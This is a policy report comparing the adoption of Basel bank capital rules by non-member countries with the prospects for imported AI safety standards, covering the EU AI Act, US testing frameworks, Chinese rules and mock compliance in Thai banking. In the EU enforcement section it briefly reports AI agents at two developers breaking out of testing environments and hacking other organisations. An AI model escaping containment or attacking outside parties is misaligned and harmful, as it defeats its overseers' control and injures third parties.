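# Will countries without frontier AI developers apply imported AI safety standards, or only adopt them on paper? Evidence from the Basel bank capital rules

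## What are the Basel rules and AI safety standards, and who writes them?

The Basel rules are international standards on how much of their own money banks must put behind their lending, and on how banks manage risk. A committee of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, has issued three versions since 1988. Most of its members come from large financial centres. The rules have no legal force, but more than 100 countries have adopted at least part of them, and most of those countries had no say in the text.

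AI safety standards are newer and more scattered. They are the laws, codes and technical documents under which developers of AI models are expected to test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report accidents. The standards that other countries look to come mostly from the United States and China, which are home to the leading developers, and the European Union, which has a law that binds anyone selling in its market. These three are the frontier powers. Most countries are non-frontier states, which have no leading AI developer and little say in the standards they import. The matching term in banking is the periphery, meaning the countries outside the core financial centres that write the Basel rules.

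### Why banks hold capital

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. That works as long as most depositors leave their money in the bank. If they suspect that the bank's loans are worth less than its debts, each does best to withdraw before the others, and the bank can fail within days. In their lecture *Bank regulation and supervision*, Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025) of the Basel Committee's secretariat count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970.

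Capital is the cushion against this. A bank's capital, or own funds, is mainly shareholders' money: what remains after subtracting everything the bank owes from everything it owns. When the bank writes off a bad loan, own funds shrink by the same amount, and depositors lose nothing until own funds run out. Shareholders have reason to keep the cushion thin, because the rest of the economy bears much of the cost of a bank failure and governments protect small depositors anyway. So regulators set a minimum. It applies to the capital ratio, which compares own funds with assets after weighting each asset by its risk:

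capital ratio = own funds ÷ risk-weighted assets (minimum: 8%)

A bank might have 600 in loans to companies, 800 in home mortgages and 500 in government bonds. Under the original Basel weights, company loans count in full, mortgages for half, and bonds of rich-country governments for nothing. Risk-weighted assets are therefore 600 + 400 + 0 = 1,000. If the bank has own funds of 100, its ratio is 10%, which is above the minimum.

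Now suppose companies default on 30 of the loans and the bank writes them off. Own funds fall to 70 and risk-weighted assets to 970, so the ratio drops to 7.2%, which breaks the rule. To get back to 8%, the bank must raise another 7.6 from shareholders or shrink its lending until the ratio recovers.

### Three versions of the rules

In 1974 the West German bank Herstatt collapsed after losses on foreign exchange, much of it traded through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, and the damage spread to other countries. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, responded by setting up the Basel Committee, which later set the 8% minimum. The committee's first agreement, in 1975, divided supervision of international banks between the home regulator, the authority where the firm is based, and the host regulator, the authority where it does business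 abroad.

Basel I followed in July 1988. It introduced risk weights and the 8% minimum, with a deadline at the end of 1992. Esho and colleagues give two motives. The Latin American debt crisis had shown that the capital of the big international banks was dwindling, and differences between national requirements gave banks from lenient countries a competitive advantage. The rule was simple but crude, since it gave loans to solid and shaky companies the same weight.

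Basel II, agreed in 2004, tried to make the ratio track risk more closely. It had three "pillars": capital minimums that now also covered operational risks such as fraud, a review of each bank by its supervisor, and public disclosure. The largest change let banks use their own statistical models, with their supervisor's approval, to work out how much capital they needed. This made the rules much more complicated. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, cites an estimate by the British central banker Andrew Haldane that a large bank might need over 200 million calculations to find its requirement under Basel II, whereas a clerk could work out the Basel I figure on the back of an envelope. Using their own models also gave banks some influence over their requirements. Esho and colleagues report that model-based weights drifted away from the standard ones, and that differences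 in the underlying risk explain little of the gap.

Basel III came out in stages from 2010, after the global financial crisis showed that banks had too much debt and too little cash. It requires more of the capital to be common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses automatically, and adds a buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets on top of the minimum. It also sets a minimum leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of all assets, regardless of risk. (Before its losses, the bank in the example had capital of 100 against assets of 1,900, or 5.3%.) New liquidity rules require banks to hold enough cash-like assets to survive 30 days of stress. The last package, from 2017, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models.

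The Basel Core Principles are a separate and much plainer document. They date from 1997 and cover the supervisor as well as the bank, including whether the supervisor is independent and whether it checks how banks manage risk. The Financial Stability Institute's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) lists 29 principles, which are meant for all banks in all countries but can be tailored for small or simple banks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use them to grade national supervision. In 2011, they and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, advised developing countries to get these basics right before moving to the advanced capital standards. Jones shows that many moved ahead anyway.

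### Who sits on the Basel Committee

Until 2009 the committee's members all came from 13 rich countries. The financial crisis made that hard to defend, and leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, called on standard-setting bodies to review their membership. In March of that year the Basel Committee (2009) announced that it would admit China, India, Brazil, Russia, Mexico, South Korea and Australia. In June it added Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, Hong Kong and Singapore, which brought the total to 27 jurisdictions. The European Union has since joined, and the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* now lists 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, none of which is a low-income country.

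A seat does not guarantee much influence. Jones argues that regulators from the newer members participate less because the older members have more staff and expertise, and that this keeps the established network in charge. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, a summary from the Oxford research project that Jones led, notes that Basel III was the first version negotiated with developing countries present, but calls their degree of influence unclear. Countries without a seat can join a consultative group, which includes Angola, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Vietnam as well as Germany, Japan and the United States. Jones argues that rich countries dominate this group too.

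The Basel rules are not backed by a treaty, and the Basel Committee's *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force". Members decide by consensus, and they commit to putting the standards into domestic law on an agreed timetable and letting their peers review the result. A bank in Frankfurt or São Paulo obeys a Basel rule only because a domestic or EU authority has turned it into law. Countries outside the committee, such as Ghana and Pakistan, have not made these commitments, so when they adopt a Basel rule, it must be for reasons other than legal duty.

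### What AI safety standards ask, and whom they bind

Several bodies issue AI safety standards, whereas the Basel Committee alone issues a single text for bank capital. The AI standards are of different kinds, and developers can ignore some but not others.

The European Union's AI Act binds developers wherever they are based, as long as they offer their models in the EU. It also covers many uses of AI and places duties on deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, such as a hospital or a bank. For developers of large models, the central duties are those on "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary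 of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission that they are building one, then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

These duties are broad, and a code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework before releasing a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework must specify what triggers an evaluation, which risks the developer looks for and how it will reduce them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show by some other route that it meets the law. The European Commission's page *The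 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Nobody could punish a breach until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, require access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. However, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Hill (2025) reported in *EU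 publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission also says its first choice is to hold private "compliance dialogues" with developers, keeping its formal powers in reserve.

The Commission's powers under the Act are facing their first serious test. This summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The developers disclosed this themselves. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission, the best-equipped AI regulator in the world, has sent both firms requests for information and is still studying the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that happened during testing.

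**The United States.** Federal rules on frontier models are voluntary on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute.

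In practice, the framework has looked less voluntary. That same month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which returned to the market on 1 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Center is an opposition think tank, but the June episodes do show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law.

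It is hard to establish what the framework now says. The administration finalised it in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Other governments cannot copy the framework without being able to read it. American federal policy instead reaches other countries through Washington's control over what American firms may sell abroad.

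The US government also tests models through a Commerce Department centre, long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the centre has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its independence is in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

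Binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is little for firms of that size. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so their future is uncertain. Neither state regulates what happens abroad, but any foreign regulator can read the safety frameworks that developers publish for California.

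**China.** China's rules are binding and focus more on the service offered to the public than on the model behind it. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out the testing. It lists 31 risks, with politically forbidden content at the top and discrimination and privacy further down, and specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market group, calls the registration process a licensing regime. The group is arguing against licensing in America and so has reason to portray China's system unfavourably, but the description is probably accurate for companies that need clearance from the authorities before launch.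 The measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a firm in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for Kenyan customers.

**International bodies.** The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish technical standards as ISO/IEC. Their best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and private auditors certify compliance. It contains no safety test that a model must pass. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it, and it spreads through such requirements. For example, a ministry can require the certificate in a tender. Poorer countries have more formal say here than they do at Basel, because national standards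 bodies vote on the drafts.

Government testing centres have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it took a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members compare methods and run joint tests. The network makes no rules and cannot inspect developers, so a member such as Kenya can mainly learn testing techniques from it.

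### Adoption and compliance

A state that imports a standard can do several quite different things with it. The bank in the earlier example, with own funds of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000, now has 30 in loans that will never be repaid.

| Term | Meaning | What happens to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Writing an international standard into domestic law, regulation or official guidance | The central bank issues a regulation with the 8% minimum |
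| Selective adoption | Openly taking some parts of a standard and leaving out others | The regulation has the 8% minimum but no liquidity rule |
| Adaptation | Openly rewriting a standard to fit local conditions | The regulation sets the minimum at 12% and allows only a short list of fixed risk weights |
| Compliance | Enforcement of the adopted rule, and the change in firms' behaviour that it requires | Inspectors make the bank write off the 30. Its ratio falls to 7.2% and it raises new capital |
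| Mock compliance | Adoption on paper without enforcement or change in behaviour | The bank keeps the 30 on its books at full value, reports 10%, and nobody corrects it |

The regulation can be word for word the same in the last two rows, but the bank in the bottom row publishes the better number. An investor who reads only the law and the accounts would pick the wrong bank. To find out whether the rule is really applied, the investor would have to go through the loans one by one. The monitoring cost is what outsiders must spend to find this out. The compliance cost is what firms and the state lose if the rule is really applied. In this case, shareholders have to put in more money, and a borrower with friends in government may lose its credit.

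The regulator may know about the bank's bad loans and choose not to act, which is called forbearance, or it may have too few inspectors to find them. Jones distinguishes the two and uses "mock compliance" mainly for the deliberate kind. The result for depositors is the same, but the remedies differ, since training inspectors does little good where a minister has told them to ignore bad loans. Jones also acknowledges that enforcement is hard to measure because it leaves little public evidence, whereas anyone can compare a national regulation with the Basel text. In her study of eleven countries and regions, she therefore mainly explains adoption, and relies on interviews and other qualitative evidence for enforcement.

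The same could happen with AI rules. A government might copy the EU's duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks and collect a safety document from each developer and deployer, but have no staff who can tell whether the documents are true. It might instead copy fewer requirements and enforce all of them. When countries without frontier developers import AI safety standards, will regulators apply them and firms change their behavior, or will only the written law change?

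## How much of the Basel rules did outside countries adopt?

Most countries outside the Basel Committee adopted Basel I. Fewer adopted Basel II and III, and those that did mostly took the simpler parts. The evidence covers only adoption, not whether regulators enforced the rules.

By 1992, four years after the committee published Basel I, many outside countries with internationally active banks were applying it. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) cites a World Bank working paper that put the number of countries at 120 by 2005, while *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) gives 125. Basel I was about 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300, and Basel III more than 600.

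### What regulators took and what they left

The best evidence on the newer rules comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. The institute first asked regulators about Basel II in 2004 and has repeated the survey several times, according to its *FSI Survey*. Jones and Zeitz grouped the answers of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee by component, with ten components for Basel II and eight for Basel III. They counted a component as adopted once the regulator had published a final rule, even if it was not yet in force.

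By 2015, 71 of the 100 jurisdictions had adopted at least one component of Basel II, and 41 had adopted at least one of Basel III. But the average was only 3.52 of ten components for Basel II and 1.34 of eight for Basel III. Fifteen jurisdictions had adopted eight or more components of Basel II, and five had adopted six or more of Basel III.

The same survey can therefore be summarized in very different ways. *Basel Standards and Developing Countries* (Beck, Dafe and colleagues, 2018) reports that 90 of the 100 countries had implemented Basel II at least partially or were doing so. That is correct, but it puts a country with one draft regulation in the same group as a country with the whole framework. GlobalCapital's *Basel II Implementation ‘Widespread’, FSI Survey Finds* similarly counted 112 countries that had implemented Basel II or planned to.

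The component count understates how fully countries adopted Basel II. Eight of the ten components are methods for measuring risk, and many of them are alternatives to one another. Three are for credit risk (borrowers not repaying), three for operational risk and two for market risk (losses when prices move). A regulator that adopted one method for each risk, plus the pillars on supervisory review and disclosure, would cover all of Basel II but score only five. The 71 adopters averaged almost exactly five, but many did leave gaps, since only 39 had adopted something from all three pillars.

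Jones and Zeitz's figures for individual parts show what regulators preferred:

| Version | Part of the rules | Adopters in 2015, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II | Capital for credit risk | 59 |
| Basel II | Capital for operational risk | 57 |
| Basel II | Capital for market risk | 38 |
| Basel II | Permission for banks to use their own models, for any risk | 19 |
| Basel III | Stricter definition of capital | 34 |
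| Basel III | Extra buffer of 2.5% | 24 |
| Basel III | Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | 21 |
| Basel III | Additional buffer that regulators can raise in a credit boom | 16 |
| Basel III | Extra requirements for banks that matter most to the domestic economy | 15 |
| Basel III | Leverage ratio | 13 |
| Basel III | Capital for the risk that a partner in a derivatives trade defaults | 10 |
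| Basel III | Extra requirements for the largest global banks | 1 |

Complexity explains much of this pattern. A regulator that lets banks use their own models needs the power to withdraw permission and staff who can find flaws in the models. To use the credit-boom buffer, it must recognise a bubble before it bursts, which is especially hard in a fast-changing economy. Relevance explains some of the rest. Hardly any outside country is home to one of the largest global banks, so most had little reason to adopt the rules for them, and only Liechtenstein did.

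Complexity can't explain the low adoption of the leverage ratio, which is the simplest rule in the table. The ratio was new in 2015, but *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) still found just 16 adopters, partly because EU countries had to report the ratio but did not yet have to meet a minimum.

Poorer countries adopted less. The Global Economic Governance Programme looked at 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries in the 2015 data, using a longer list of 22 components that includes a stopgap 2009 revision of Basel II. Nineteen of the 45 had adopted none and stayed with Basel I. Another 21 had adopted one to nine, and five had adopted 10 to 13.

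All these figures come from regulators' own replies to a voluntary survey. Nobody outside verified the replies, although Jones and Zeitz cite spot checks of national legislation that mostly matched them. The larger problem is probably that regulators with progress to report had more reason to reply, so true adoption may well have been lower. The survey also covered only whether a rule existed, not whether inspectors applied it, so Jones and Zeitz "draw no inferences about substantive compliance".

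### Which countries adopted more

Jones and Zeitz used regressions to test which features of a country were associated with deeper adoption. They looked at Basel II adoption as of 2008, when several large emerging economies were still outside the Basel Committee, and Basel III adoption as of 2015. They tested a few features at a time, controlling for the depth of the financial sector, measured as credit to the private sector relative to GDP.

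Depth was the most reliable predictor of adoption. Countries one standard deviation deeper, or about 39 percentage points of GDP, adopted roughly two more components of Basel II but only 0.3 more of Basel III. Among countries of similar depth, those with at least one domestic bank operating abroad adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II and 0.76 more of Basel III, though the Basel II estimate is only weakly significant. Countries with a few dominant banks also adopted more, as did countries where private investors and auditors already monitored banks closely. Countries with better scores for regulatory quality adopted more of Basel II, but the scores had no clear relation to adoption of Basel III.

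The amount of capital that banks already held did not predict adoption. Banks in many developing countries report capital well above the Basel minimum, because national rules require it or because business there is volatile, so on reported figures adopting the minimum ratio often cost them little. In a 2011 World Bank survey that Jones and Zeitz cite, only 15% of regulators outside the committee said that Basel II had significantly affected bank capital.

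Corruption did not predict adoption either. That makes sense if adoption means publishing a rule, which a corrupt government can do as easily as an honest one. The number of supervisors per bank showed no effect, but the data are poor, with China reporting 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand seven.

These results are suggestive at best. Missing data cut most of the samples to between 50 and 90 countries. Countries with deep financial markets also tend to have capable regulators and banks with foreign branches, so the regressions can't show which of these matters most. Jones and Zeitz offer the results as "proofs of concept".

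### What has changed since 2015

Hohl and colleagues surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the committee in May 2018 and found that 60 used Basel III, 10 used Basel II and 30 still used Basel I. To count as a Basel III country, a jurisdiction needed the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the Basel II methods for measuring risk, but not the liquidity rules or the leverage ratio.

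The figure of 60 jurisdictions makes the spread of Basel III look more voluntary than it was. Thirty-one of them are in Europe, and most of those follow EU legislation, so their national regulators had little choice. The institute's 2013 and 2014 surveys left out EU members, so it is also risky to read the later total as growth. Outside Europe, 29 of 67 jurisdictions had Basel III capital rules, including six of 23 in the Americas. If the 34 jurisdictions that had adopted the new definition of capital by 2015 are a fair baseline, adoption outside Europe rose, but not dramatically.

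Richer countries were much more likely to adopt the newer rules. The World Bank's *Standards in Finance* reports that in 2016, 84% of high-income countries used Basel III, compared with 43% of upper-middle-income countries and about a third of lower-middle-income ones. No low-income country used it, and almost two-thirds of low-income countries were still on Basel I. Some poorer countries have since adopted newer rules. Of the eleven countries and regions in Jones's study, three had adopted some part of Basel II or III in 2015, and all but Ethiopia had done so by January 2019.

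For the newest survey, *Banking Survey 2023*, Celis, Galindo and Rojas Suárez (2024) questioned authorities in 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries. *Stylized Facts on the Quality of Banking Regulation in Latin America*, their report on the results, finds that 75% had adopted Basel III for at least some institutions, and that 44% still allowed Basel I or II alongside it. Three of the participants, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, sit on the committee, but most of the others must also have adopted Basel III for the share to be so high. Compared with six of 23 countries in 2018, this suggests a real increase in adoption, even allowing for the different mix of countries.

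There seems to be no newer count for the rest of the world. The World Bank's chapter in *World Development Report 2025* still relies on the survey from 2016. The Basel Committee tracks adoption up to September 2026, but only among its own members. A quarter of them had still not published all the final Basel III rules that were due in January 2023.

### Leaving parts out openly

Selective adoption need not be a sign of bad faith, because the Basel text is a standard for internationally active banks, not a law, and many outside countries have no such banks. Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of their 100 jurisdictions had changed or left out some part of the capital rules. The changes often made the rules stricter. Of the 30 countries on Basel I, 17 set a minimum capital ratio above Basel's 8%, in some cases as high as 15%. Most of the 30 required no capital for market risk, which is reasonable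 where banks do little trading.

Kenya chose deliberately which Basel rules to adopt. According to Beck and colleagues, its central bank adopted the standard methods of Basel II, left out those that rely on banks' own models, and wrote liquidity requirements that are simpler than Basel III's but arguably suit Kenyan banks better. A foreign investor can see what is missing by reading the regulation, whereas mock compliance would deceive that investor. Te Velde distinguishes selective adoption from mock compliance, listing Kenya under the first and Vietnam and Nigeria under the second.

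The number of components a country has adopted is therefore a poor guide to its sincerity, because a regulator that enforces two components has changed more than one that has published ten and enforces none.

A country that openly adopts only some of the Basel rules can still leave its banks less safe. When banks use their own models, the leverage ratio or a floor under the capital requirement the models produce limits the damage if a model understates risk. According to Hohl and colleagues' figures, 15 Basel III countries outside Europe allowed such models. Six of them had the leverage ratio and none had the floor, so the other nine had neither safeguard, as anyone could have seen by reading their rules.

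### Advice to go slowly, and why many did not

In 2011, the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board had also officially recommended holding back and putting the Core Principles first. The reasoning is that Basel II and III assume a supervisor with independence, legal powers and good information. Many outside countries lack these, and a supervisor without them has little use for a more refined capital ratio. Jones and Zeitz give the example of French-speaking West Africa, where a 2009 study found that the regional banking commission had too little power to make banks correct violations.

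The newer rules may also miss the main dangers. Jones and Zeitz cite a 2013 Financial Stability Board report for the view that Basel III relies too heavily on capital ratios for many developing countries. It focuses less on weaknesses such as banks setting aside too little money for loans that are likely to fail. Basel II can also bring little change where few companies have ratings from credit rating agencies. Its standard method bases risk weights on those ratings, and without them the weights end up close to those of Basel I.

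The Basel Committee has never asked non-member countries to adopt all of its rules. The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) confirms that the capital and liquidity standards apply only to internationally active banks in member countries. A 2019 joint statement said that even those banks need not use their own models.

Many regulators still went further, partly because the advice was inconsistent in practice. Beck and colleagues found that the IMF and the World Bank themselves encouraged regulators to adopt Basel II and III, and sometimes explicitly recommended it. Regulators also met colleagues abroad who called the newer standards the "gold standard". Adopting a ready-made text saves a regulator the work of writing its own, and if a crisis comes, the regulator can say that it followed international best practice.

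Other reasons concerned business abroad. Politicians who wanted to attract investors or build a financial centre saw the latest Basel version as a sign of sophistication, and banks planning to expand needed to reassure foreign regulators. In the World Bank and Basel Committee's survey, which drew 90 usable replies in 2020, some jurisdictions with full or stricter rules said they wanted to help their banks keep correspondent relationships, the accounts at foreign banks through which they make international payments. Others mentioned credit ratings or peer pressure.

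Iran is an extreme case. Jones recounts that in January 2016, three days after economic sanctions were lifted, its central bank governor announced that he would move quickly to implement the latest international banking standards. Foreign companies were looking for opportunities in Iran but saw its banks as a critical weakness, and the governor wanted to reassure them. Such an announcement can start to improve a country's reputation before any bank has raised new capital.

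## How can a country meet a capital rule on paper only?

A regulator can keep the 8% capital minimum in force and still let weak banks pass, because a bank's reported capital depends on how much it admits to having lost on its loans. Basel I set the minimum but gave little guidance on how to count losses. In *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (2004), the political scientist Andrew Walter showed how several East Asian governments used this freedom after the financial crisis of 1997–98.

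### How hidden losses change the ratio

When a bank expects to lose money on a loan, it makes a provision by deducting the expected loss from its profits, and so from its own funds, before the loss is final. Suppose the bank in the earlier example reports bad loans of 24, all to companies, and expects to recover half the money, so it has made provisions of 12. After those provisions, it has own funds of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000, which gives a ratio of 10%.

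Now suppose an examiner goes through the files and finds that the bad loans really come to 120. If the bank will again lose half, it needs provisions of 60:

extra loss = 60 − 12 = 48

own funds = 100 − 48 = 52

risk-weighted assets = 1,000 − 48 = 952

capital ratio = 52 ÷ 952 = 5.5%

The bank is well below the minimum and needs about 24 in new capital to return to 8%. Basel III's leverage ratio would not have exposed the problem, because it uses the same overstated capital figure. The bank would have reported a leverage ratio of 5.3%, when the true ratio was 2.8%, just under the leverage minimum. The bank can carry on as before until someone examines the loans, because hidden losses do not stop it from paying depositors who want their money back.

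### Three ways to report a better ratio

Walter documents three methods, with most of the detail coming from Thailand.

The simplest way is to classify bad loans as good ones. After the crisis, most countries in the region adopted the standard rule that a loan is bad once payments are three months late. But a Thai bank could sign a restructuring agreement with a borrower in trouble and move the loan from "doubtful" or "loss" to the milder category "substandard". After three months of payments, or three instalments, the loan counted as healthy again, whereas American banks had to wait for six months of payments. In April 2000 the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, let banks count some restructured loans as healthy immediately. In the example, a bank that restructures 96 of its 120 in bad loans can report only 24 in bad loans.

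Many of the Thai loans went bad a second time, according to the central bank's figures on "re-entry" bad loans. Unlike Indonesian banks, Thai banks did not have to publish how much restructured debt they were counting as healthy, so outsiders could not correct the banks' figures. By contrast, DBS, Singapore's largest bank, counted a loan as bad once the borrower asked to restructure it, according to its *Management Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2002).

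A bank can also overvalue collateral. Asian banks usually lend against property, and they could deduct much of the property's value when calculating provisions for a bad loan. Suppose the 120 in bad loans is secured on land worth 60, so the bank needs provisions of 60. If an appraiser values the land at 100, the bank needs only 20. It then reports a ratio of 9.3% instead of 5.5%, even though it has admitted to every bad loan.

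The Bank of Thailand defined the value of collateral as its probable price "under normal market conditions", with no transaction costs. In a property slump, a bank that seizes a building cannot sell it at that price. Thai and Indonesian banks also had trouble seizing property because the legal procedures worked badly. Walter argues that a cautious regulator would not have let them make the deduction. DBS's *Bank Reserve Accounting* (2000), a guide for investors written with the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, describes a stricter practice in which DBS marked property down to its forced-sale value.

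The last method is to broaden the definition of capital. Thai regulators, unlike American regulators, let banks count certain hybrid securities, which are part share and part debt, as Tier 1 capital, the highest grade. If the bank with a true ratio of 5.5% sells hybrids worth 30 and puts the money in government bonds, it can report a ratio of 8.6%. Japan let banks count expected tax savings, which made up more than half of its major banks' Tier 1 capital.

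Hybrids are less clearly a pretence than the other two methods, because they bring in real money. AsianInvestor's *DBS Thai Danu raises $343 million in new funds* describes hybrids that a Thai bank sold in 1999. These hybrids paid nothing in years without a profit, investors could not demand their money back, and the hybrids would turn into ordinary shares if the bank's Tier 1 ratio fell below 4%. The holders would therefore have shared in losses much as shareholders do.

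### A bank that was solvent only under Thai rules

The bank that sold those hybrids, DBS Thai Danu, was one of Thailand's smallest lenders, and DBS owned most of it. It published its own accounts under Thai rules, but DBS also had to include it in the group's accounts under Singapore's. Investors could therefore see the same bank measured in two ways:

| | Thai rules | Singapore rules |
|---|---|---|
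| Provisions for bad loans, 1998 | 7 billion baht, with more to follow by 2000 | 25 billion baht at once |
| Bad loans, end of 2001 | 5.8% of all loans | 27.7% |
| Bad loans, end of 2002 | 5.1% | 25.4% |
| Net assets, end of 2001 | Positive | Negative |

The 1998 figures come from DBS's *Annual Report 1998* (1999). Thailand let its banks spread new provisions over five half-year periods, whereas Singapore required them immediately. The 2001 and 2002 percentages come from Walter, who took them from DBS's accounts.

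DBS's *Notes to the Consolidated Financial Statements* (2002) put the outside shareholders' part of Thai Danu at minus S$277 million under Singapore rules. A year later the figure was minus S$255 million, according to DBS's *Annual Report 2002* (2003). Walter calls the bank "technically insolvent" by Singapore's standards. DBS did not use that phrase, and pointed out that the extra provisions were for losses Thai Danu had not yet suffered.

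Part of the gap in bad loans may be harmless. According to DBS's guide for investors, the group was slower than American banks to remove hopeless loans from its books, which raised its reported bad loans without affecting its income. But slow removal cannot explain why net assets were positive under one set of rules and negative under the other. DBS attributed that to differences in provisions and in the treatment of "certain equity instruments", presumably the hybrids.

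A sale of bad loans gives some idea of which rules came closer to the actual losses. AsianInvestor's *Thai Danu achieves landmark bad loan sale* reports that the bank auctioned 77% of its bad debts. Buyers paid 8.4 billion baht, a little more than a quarter of the loans' face value of 31 billion. The price probably exaggerates the losses, because buyers of bad loans expect a discount for the legal trouble ahead, but it still suggests that light provisions were too small.

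Walter found a very similar gap at UOB-Radhanasin, another Thai bank with a Singaporean parent. Two banks are too few to represent a whole banking system, and banks that came under foreign ownership during a crisis may have been weaker than most. Thai-owned banks did not publish a second set of figures under stricter rules, so outsiders could not make the same comparison for them.

The 5.8% figure was correct under Thai rules, so Thai Danu's accounts were not fraudulent. Thailand did not clearly breach Basel I either, because Basel I left such matters to national authorities. In *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, a study of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Chey (2006) uses the term "cosmetic compliance" for cases like this, in which the authorities help banks meet the explicit terms of a standard while letting them ignore its purpose.

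### Official ratios and outside ratings

If accounting rules differ this much, official capital ratios should be a poor guide to which banks are sound. Walter compared the average ratios of the main banks in early 2002 with financial strength ratings from the credit rating agency Moody's. The ratings run from A (strongest) to E (weakest) and exclude any help a government might give.

| Country or territory | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
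|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |

Indonesian banks reported far higher capital ratios than American banks but received the lowest possible rating. Thai banks reported slightly higher ratios than American banks but were rated much lower.

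The table is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Without Indonesia and the United States, the ratios match the ratings fairly well, with Singapore and Hong Kong at the top on both and Japan and South Korea at the bottom. A strength rating also reflects more than capital, so a low one does not prove that a bank is hiding losses. The Thai Danu accounts are better evidence of hidden losses, because the bank is the same and only the rules differ.

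### Where compliance breaks down

Walter identifies four points at which a country can fail to comply with an international standard:

- **Ratification:** the legislature refuses to pass the necessary law.
- **Forbearance:** the government has the law but deliberately does not enforce it.
- **Administration:** the agency in charge does not carry the law out, because it lacks skilled staff, takes bribes or has its own reasons to resist.
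- **Private firms:** banks and companies evade the rule, often because the courts are weak or corrupt.

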